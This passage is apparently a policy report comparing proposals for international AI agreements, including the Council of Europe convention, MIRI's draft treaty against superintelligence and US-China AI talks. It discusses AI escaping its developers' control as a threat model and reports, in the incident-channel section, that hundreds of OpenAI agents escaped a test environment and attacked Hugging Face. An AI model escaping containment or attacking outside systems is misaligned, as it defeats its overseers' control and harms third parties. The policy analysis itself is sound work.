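The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore mostly not cover a dangerous model that a company had trained but not released, or the same model in a defence ministry.

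*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi, 2026), where Hoxtell works, republished the study in March 2026. American officials wanted the agreement to cover national security, reasoning that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could not then join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had not given the European Commission a mandate to agree, because they had insisted on an exemption for national security in the EU's own AI Act.

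The roles were reversed over private companies, which the Commission wanted the convention to cover by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. As a result, each party must address the risks from other companies, but it can choose to do so through "appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's duties to them, and it can change its choice at any time. Norway and Ukraine chose differently in their declarations. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the duties to companies through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

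GPPi's summary of the study calls this an exemption for the private sector, which is a little too strong because every party must take some action on the risks that companies create. But it would be hard to prove that a government's measures were not "appropriate".

### Reporting, oversight and entry into force

Each party must report to the COP within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and companies. The COP will decide what the reports must cover. It can also recommend interpretations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors, and states that disagree must use negotiation or other peaceful means. The main check is domestic, since every party must have an independent body with enough powers and money to oversee compliance. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, but its exemptions are so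 wide that few governments would need others.

The convention also gives little detail on how its duties would become stricter. The preamble notes that further instruments may supplement the convention, and the COP can consider them, but the convention lists no protocols and sets no timetable. Amendments need every party's acceptance.

Albania became the 21st and latest known signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, five are other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the last is the EU, which signed for its 27 members. The EU's ratification is still the only one known, and it does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members. Unless EU countries join separately, those three must come from the other members, most of which are small. Switzerland was still discussing ratification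 at the conference described in *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (Council of Europe, 2026).

Even if the four missing ratifications, including those three, came in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force until 1 April 2027, because it has a waiting period of at least three months. The Council of Europe set up its first committee on the subject in September 2019, so putting fairly light duties into force among mostly like-minded states will have taken more than seven years.

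### What the compromises bought

Hoxtell describes the central trade-off in the negotiations as one between the depth of the convention and the number of states it would attract. European governments gave ground on precision fairly easily because they already had the AI Act, and officials knew that complying with it would satisfy the convention. Hoxtell thinks the compromises made the convention more durable and more widely acceptable, but will probably make it less effective.

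General duties that do not mention particular technologies will become outdated more slowly than a computation threshold. Hoxtell compares the convention with the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which is still in use and has spread well beyond Europe. A light treaty also makes it easier for a country with little experience of AI law to get started. The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute have developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on rights, and about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on it in June 2025. Uruguay has signed the convention, and Brazil, Ghana and South Korea are among the countries that have shown interest in becoming observers.

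The gain in participation is much less certain. The most important signature was the American one, which the Europeans secured by giving up default coverage of companies. But Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. If it doesn't, the other parties will have weakened the text without binding the United States. The concession may still prove worthwhile if Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom ratify, since they wanted it too.

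China, India and Russia took no part in the talks. Under Article 31, a state outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the parties. This is more restrictive than Hoxtell's description of the convention as universally open. States that miss the drafting can stay out for years. Villalobos and Maas note that India has never joined the Budapest Convention, and Brazil stayed out until 2022, partly because neither had helped to write it.

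Sixty-eight representatives of civil society groups and companies were observers and could speak in plenary sessions, but governments wrote the text in a separate drafting group. They closed this group to everyone else to speed up the work and stop leaks. The group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not easily consult their own members, and those that received drafts had little time to comment.

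The campaigners won some concessions, including the duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and the wording that ties national security work to international law. They failed to get explicit bans or default coverage of companies. Hoxtell reports that far fewer business representatives came to the plenaries after a full draft appeared in July 2023, apparently because little in it worried them. Their absence is probably better evidence of how demanding the duties are than anything in the preamble.

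Shutting campaigners out of the negotiations may make an agreement less effective as well as less democratic. If foreign governments are unlikely to punish a breach, most of the pressure to comply will come from a country's own courts, journalists and activists. Those groups will find it harder to use a text they knew little about while governments were writing it.

### How the ozone duties deepened

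Supporters of light duties expect those duties to grow, and the ozone treaties are their best example. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised "appropriate measures", research and exchanges of data, but did not limit any chemicals. They had tried and failed to agree on controls for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, so they also passed a resolution asking for a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987.

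Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had firmly established the hole's cause, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances that the protocol controls, and every UN member has joined.

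The protocol discouraged states from staying outside. It could take effect only after countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no party had to act without most of the others. Parties then had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later products that contained them. A country that made refrigerators with CFCs could therefore lose its export markets by refusing to join.

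The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had held back, joined in 1991 and 1992, after the fund was set up. The parties could also tighten limits on already listed chemicals without a new round of ratifications.

### Why the climate duties struggled

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 started in much the same way. Industrialised countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but were not bound to do so. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave them binding targets for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no targets, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind. The United States never ratified, and the protocol took more than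 seven years to enter into force because it needed Russia to join. A second round of targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country must set its own target and report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. This brought in nearly every country, including China and, for a time, the United States. But the legal duties to cut emissions were lighter than under Kyoto. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes part of the delay in cutting emissions to the lack of concrete duties in the original convention.

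The form of the treaties cannot explain the difference, because the ozone and climate regimes both began with a vague convention. CFCs came from a small number of chemical companies, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when substitutes began to look feasible. American officials calculated that the Montreal Protocol would save the United States far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered almost the whole economy, the alternatives were expensive, and each country would bear the full cost of its own cuts while sharing the benefits with everyone.

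The trade restrictions and the fund mattered too, but they were practical partly because the problem was small. A ban on trade in CFCs affected a few industries, whereas a similar ban for carbon would have affected most manufactured goods. Climate treaties have also had funds, but none large enough to pay for replacing poorer countries' energy systems.

The Vienna Convention's own contribution is unclear. It gave negotiators a forum and a date, but it entered into force less than four months before the Montreal Protocol did. Governments that wanted to control CFCs might well have agreed to do so without it.

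### Whether AI allows the time

A duty to test frontier AI models looks more like CFC controls than limits on development do. Few companies build these models, and testing one costs little compared with training it. Parties could also close their markets to untested models from other countries, much as the Montreal Protocol closed them to CFCs. A duty to test could therefore deepen fairly quickly. Limits on development look more like climate policy, or may be even harder to agree on, because governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military power, and no one can offer a substitute.

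Even the successful example took almost four years to get from a framework to binding limits.

| Regime | Framework adopted | First protocol adopted | Protocol in force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Nearly 4 years |
| Biodiversity | June 1992 | January 2000 | September 2003 | Over 11 years |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | Nearly 13 years |

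If states adopted an AI framework in November 2027, when the Secretary-General's year ends, its first protocol would enter into force in the second half of 2031 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or in 2040 at the pace of the climate treaties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warned in 2024 of a small chance that AI would pose global-scale risks within a few years. Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can safely begin with vague duties, so they want specific ones in the first text.

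Drafters could save time by negotiating the framework and its first protocol together, as CIGI's plan would allow. They could also follow the Montreal Protocol's rule on entry into force, so that the AI protocol takes effect only once the countries with most of the world's frontier computing power have joined, rather than any five signatories. Such a protocol might never take effect, but it would do little without the United States and China.

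## The case for strict limits on AI development

Supporters of strict limits object that a short list of prohibitions or a framework with light duties would let companies go on building more capable AI. They fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what people want. If one escaped control and could kill people everywhere, it would not matter which country had built it or which treaties that country had joined.

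### How an agreement can fail when everyone complies

Suppose every country with frontier developers accepts a duty to test models before release, and all of them comply. The agreement could still fail, because a model could escape from its developer during training, before the duty applied.

Most treaties protect people roughly in proportion to how much of the world they cover. If half the world's countries cut their emissions, the planet warms less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept down the number of nuclear-armed states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that even one such exception would be too dangerous for superintelligence.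 They estimate that if only the United States stopped development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

These figures also make the argument less absolute than it sounds. A two-year delay has some value if researchers use it well, and Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. In a reply to critics, MIRI calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker", as long as the members control the supply of AI chips. The argument is therefore strong against a treaty that leaves out a whole route to superintelligence or a country with many chips, but much weaker against one that leaves out a country with few chips, such as Paraguay.

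The argument also depends on the danger being real. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause human extinction, but many researchers disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at everything, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, while most gave a lower figure. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would accept a one-in-ten risk from a nuclear plant.

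### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement with fifteen articles. The first forbids states to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. It therefore relies mainly on limits on training, and presumes that anyone who breaks them is trying to build superintelligence.

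An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. A technical body under the Council would employ the specialists, track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change a limit for up to thirty days.

The limits on training use compute, measured in FLOP:

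| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

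The cap is low, at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training, so they set the cap low to leave a wide margin for error.

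The duties on chips are just as demanding. States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller one would be of little use for a prohibited project. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

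The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own timetable, which allows authorities up to two years to find the smallest clusters. Because the draft's wording is that each party "ensures" the result, a government could be in breach by the fifth month despite doing its best.

The limits on research would cover new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, ways to spread training across many sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to punish people who carried it out. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

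### What happens to violators and non-members

A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then send inspectors, who must get access within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

The most controversial article allows "protective actions" against any state or group when credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states must try sanctions and similar measures first. Non-members would face the same threat, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. A departing member would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

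Because the Council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Each could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the rules. A state could still take protective action without the Council's permission, since the Council reviews such action afterwards. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend on what each one's spies could find and what each was willing to threaten.

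### Why each duty needs the others

AI improves through more computing power, better algorithms and better data. If governments capped only computing power, researchers would keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it, and models under the cap would become dangerous. If governments restricted only research, companies could apply methods they already know on a much larger scale.

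The other duties are needed to enforce these two. States cannot enforce a cap on training without knowing where the chips are, and a register of existing chips is of little use if a factory can secretly supply new ones. Research on spreading training over many small sites would let developers avoid the register. Unless members deny chips to countries outside the agreement, a company that dislikes the rules can move to one of them.

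Some evidence suggests that chip controls alone would not be enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which would fall below the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A cap on training would stop researchers from finding out which ones work at scale, so the cap would also support the limits on research.

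This makes the draft hard to weaken. Negotiators usually reach agreement by dropping the most disputed terms, which here would probably be the limits on research. The remaining duties would still slow AI development for a while, but they would protect less each year.

### An earlier compute cap

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹. Their treaty was stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, as it also prohibited possessing and using models above the cap. It did not restrict research. Instead, states would meet at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall as algorithms improved. They left the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks "in good faith", whereas MIRI's draft would create one from the start.

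### Sovereignty

The draft would place heavy demands on every member and give most of them little say. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector. Brazil would have no vote on the Council, and amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. By joining, a state without a vote would consent in advance to changes it could not refuse.

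Scher and colleagues reply that the Council could grow, that its members would pay the regular budget, and that sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. They note that American regulators keep resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. The American inspectors are a poor precedent because they work for their own government. The START I treaty of 1991 is a better one. In the treaty's first few years, American and Soviet (later Russian) teams carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear forces. But those teams inspected missiles, whereas AI inspectors would see the code and data of some of the world's most valuable companies.

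A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would share power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection. This is fairer to other countries and removes the veto over inspections. But eight other governments could send inspectors into an American laboratory against Washington's wishes, which would make the United States even less likely to sign.

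### Limits on scientific work

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. They defend it as the only way to close that route, and hope to keep the restrictions narrow. But nobody has yet said exactly what the restrictions would cover. In November 2025, MIRI conceded that it had no good working definition of restricted research. Scher's 2026 paper also leaves the definition open, though it lists 28 ways to check or support compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors.

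The definition matters because people could go to prison for getting it wrong. In the United States, a ban on teaching or publishing AI research would face a challenge under the First Amendment. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. The best chance for a ruling came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case.

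Critics also worry that tracking researchers and centralising computers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues respond that superintelligence is the greater danger, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply works only if someone can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues mostly doubt. It should therefore appeal more to people who are optimistic about the technology than to those who share MIRI's main fear.

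A newer problem is that AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Monitoring software closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but software is easier to copy and hide. MIRI's draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models can do so when a treaty is signed, states will have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train them. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, reaches the same conclusion for any model that is already catastrophically dangerous.

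### The incentive to cheat

A government would have no reason to build superintelligence in secret if it were sure the result would kill its own people, but if it were only half convinced, it might cheat to gain an advantage or because it suspected its rival of cheating first.

MIRI replies that frightened leaders would insist on whatever checks they needed. It calls this "verification at gunpoint", meaning that states would have to prove they are not building superintelligence or other states would destroy their means of doing so. MIRI still expects some chips to escape monitoring, with the combined computing power of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. By the draft's own figures, 10,000 H100s working together would pass the 10²⁴ cap in little more than a day. Hidden chips would probably be scattered and would wear out over time, and a single model just above the cap might be harmless. But the upper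 end of MIRI's range is still worrying because it would be enough for a serious project.

Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the temptation to cheat may grow the longer a pause lasts. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower, either of which could secretly break out. Cooperation can hold as long as each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to prevent cheating. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. If both countries also do matched and verified safety research, it can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

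Those numbers depend on the assumptions in the example, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. The draft includes a possible remedy: it lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If Gan is right about the cause, that limit should be a central duty rather than optional.

### Force against non-members

If a treaty must cover every state and some refuse to join, its members have to persuade or coerce them. MIRI would start with incentives, such as access to the coalition's computers and help paying for monitoring. Sanctions would come next, with sabotage and military strikes as the last resort.

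Scher and colleagues argue that governments already attack weapons programmes they fear, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They argue that written rules would restrain such attacks by requiring an attacker to state its reasons publicly, keep to AI targets and stop once the threat had ended. But neither Iran nor Iraq could respond with nuclear weapons. North Korea built its own bomb despite heavy sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Russia, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and no seat on the proposed Council, so a strike on one of their data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

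The legal basis is also weak. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and most governments reject the idea that a state may strike first against a distant threat. Members could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but they could not make that promise on behalf of a non-member. The attacker would also decide for itself, at least at first, whether its evidence was credible, and some accused projects would turn out to be harmless.

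A milder proposal, by eva b and co-authors on the forum LessWrong, would have middle powers start a binding agreement without the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them, until others joined. This avoids starting with threats of war, though it is hard to see how middle powers could put enough pressure on both Washington and Beijing.

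### Whether a great power would sign

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also wrote that the agreement would prevent useful AI from being built, cause losses for industry and investors, leak sensitive information, and end the American lead. China might instead object that the agreement would preserve that lead, since the more powerful American models would stay in use while Chinese companies could no longer catch up.

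Governments would also want to know when the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that most proposals plan for an end because broad limits mean giving up so many benefits. One simple way is to raise the compute cap once states have met an agreed condition. MIRI suggests conditions such as a record of solving AI control problems over several years, but leaves the details open. Permanently relaxing the cap would need the Council's consent, so each superpower could veto the other's progress in AI.

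MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or growing alarm among policymakers could create it. It also sketches a gradual route, in which the United States and China would first renounce some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) adds that rivals have formed military alliances before when they faced an urgent common threat. That is true, but experts still dispute the danger from AI, which makes it harder to recognize than an invading army.

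Others doubt that a lack of alarm is the only obstacle. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that a similar treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI would struggle in China because it is based on a misunderstanding of how a one-party state works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to steer AI development than to restrict it, and that joint safety research might succeed even if other efforts fail.

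### Necessary and feasible

The claim that nothing weaker would be enough is separate from the claim that governments could adopt and keep such strict duties. The first depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, whether developers could recognise the danger in time to stop, and whether a less restrictive approach would work. For example, some companies hope to use AI to solve the problem of controlling more advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Someone who trusts safety tests more than they do could accept much of their case and still prefer a pause that begins only when a model fails its tests, as Scholefield and colleagues propose.

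In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their plan was technically feasible if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress in AI could undermine it. They also said that the political will did not exist. Even a perfect argument that the duties are necessary would not create inspectors or make China trust American declarations, but it could change what leaders want, which is MIRI's main hope.

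A failed attempt could also do harm. MIRI itself warns that if only some countries halt, the reckless ones will race ahead. A government that thinks strict limits are necessary but not yet achievable might therefore start by tracking chips and funding research on verification, so that it could impose them later. *The Closing Window* explores how to keep that option open. The companion draft from If Anyone Builds It advises against stopping at such steps, because its drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

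## The case for voluntary commitments before binding ones

Governments that are not ready for strict limits could still agree to promises that have no legal force, such as sharing test methods or warning each other of accidents. Sceptics of early lawmaking want states and companies to begin with such promises and add binding duties later, once people know which ones are worth having. The United States and China took roughly this course in 2026.

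### Reasons to wait

Supporters of a framework convention point out that a precise treaty could lock in the wrong rules. Voluntary testing plans carry less of that risk, because a company can rewrite one in a week. But delaying binding rules is also risky, because AI is advancing quickly and a dangerous model could appear while governments are still learning. Drafters can reduce the risk of locking in the wrong rules by putting the tests in an annex that is easy to change.

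Rivals may also find it easier to start with low-risk exchanges. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), suggested beginning with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. For example, officials could explain how they test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without sharing the test questions. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think safety talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because the talks could reveal this information, Beijing has as much reason to say little as Washington has to attend.

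Some people also fear that a treaty everyone ignores will discredit the next one, though broken voluntary pledges can breed cynicism too. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 only partly supports this fear. In it, states including Japan, Italy and Germany renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan invaded Manchuria three years later, and the pact became a byword for empty promises. Yet the Nuremberg prosecutors relied on it after World War II, and the UN Charter contains a stronger version of the same ban.

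### The Beijing and Washington summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", The Standard reported in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same. But by July the US government had still not issued its own statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

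Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi then visited Washington, each government published its own account of what had been agreed. Both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term.

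The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). None of this requires either government to restrict any model. That suited Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

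### What the incident channel leaves open

EconoTimes found that by mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel between Washington and Beijing, which incidents to report, or what either side should do after an alert. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public statements left unclear whether Washington should warn Beijing if something similar happened again, or how soon. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

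Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary, went much further than either official text, though it is not government policy. It called for a common scale of AI risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. It also argued that the channel must not remain a verbal agreement.

The two countries' trade promises show why such details matter. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that China was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised, but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. Because these promises set specific amounts, Washington could see a shortfall and complain about it. A government that stays silent about an AI incident has not clearly broken any promise,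 because neither side has published a threshold for reporting one.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the November talks

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC about what sounded like a new agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne carried the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

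A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first half of that statement, but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

China's official account does not mention a military agreement. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump names "super intelligence" as one area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. Bessent may still be right, but a state has weak grounds for accusing another of breaking a promise that only the accuser has described. By contrast, both governments publicly confirmed the narrower 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

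It is unclear whether the planned dialogue took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that in October a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman would not give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next exchange was set for that month. By early December there was no known public report of a meeting, though officials may have met without announcing it.

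### Whether either government could carry out a promise

Even a sincere promise needs an agency to carry it out. Asia Society argues that neither country has one for frontier AI, because the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing AI models, which it does through voluntary agreements with the leading companies, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release so that agencies could assess the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but companies can refuse.

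China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of research institutes. The network itself does not test models, although some of its members do. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the relevant ministries and security services.

Talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since generalist diplomats ran the talks without support from a technical agency. It expects the new talks to take at least one to two years and to produce technical exchanges and small steps on cyber and biological risks rather than a single arms-control treaty.

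The case for delaying binding commitments is stronger if states break treaties mostly because they lack the capacity to comply. But governments often build that capacity because a treaty requires it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to set up or designate a national authority, and many countries had no such body before they joined. If the United States and China wait until they have strong AI agencies before accepting any duties, they may never have a pressing reason to create those agencies.

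### What the two governments say about binding global rules

The American government has been openly hostile to global regulation of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the same week, Trump backed a binding rule that already exists, promising to lead an effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, using AI to help verify compliance.

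China is friendlier to global governance, at least in general terms. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported UN discussions on creating an international AI institution and called for standards based on broad consensus and respect for each country's policies. In November 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman again urged governments to cooperate on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). China also told a UN meeting in 2018 that it wanted a binding protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few, if any, real systems.

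The two governments therefore disagree far more about the UN than about their own companies. Neither government's position includes a binding international limit on what its frontier developers may build.

### A US-led forum or an international agency

In the *Financial Times* on 2 July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something between talks and a treaty. It was a "simple framework" for advanced AI, with a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, replied four days later in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). Both had worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. They thought such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that Altman had not mentioned the UN in the week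 when its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva.

Some have called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They consider voluntary commitments useful but argue that these "cannot substitute for public authority" and that a few companies should not define the public interest for everyone else.

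The proposals are closer than this exchange suggests. The agency would not license every model, and it could begin as a coalition of willing states and companies without waiting for a universal treaty. At first, it might impose no more binding duties than Altman's forum. The main difference is who would be in charge. An American forum could probably move faster and would include the leading companies, but China would have little reason to accept its conclusions. An agency with wide membership would have a better claim to speak for countries that use AI without building it.

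Chesterman and Hall hope that middle powers will start the agency, so that the United States and China cannot delay it. Their candidates include the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan. Less than three months later, 21 governments called for mandatory testing and suggested a new international body, but none of those four joined them.

### What companies have promised

While governments talked, AI companies made several sets of promises of their own.

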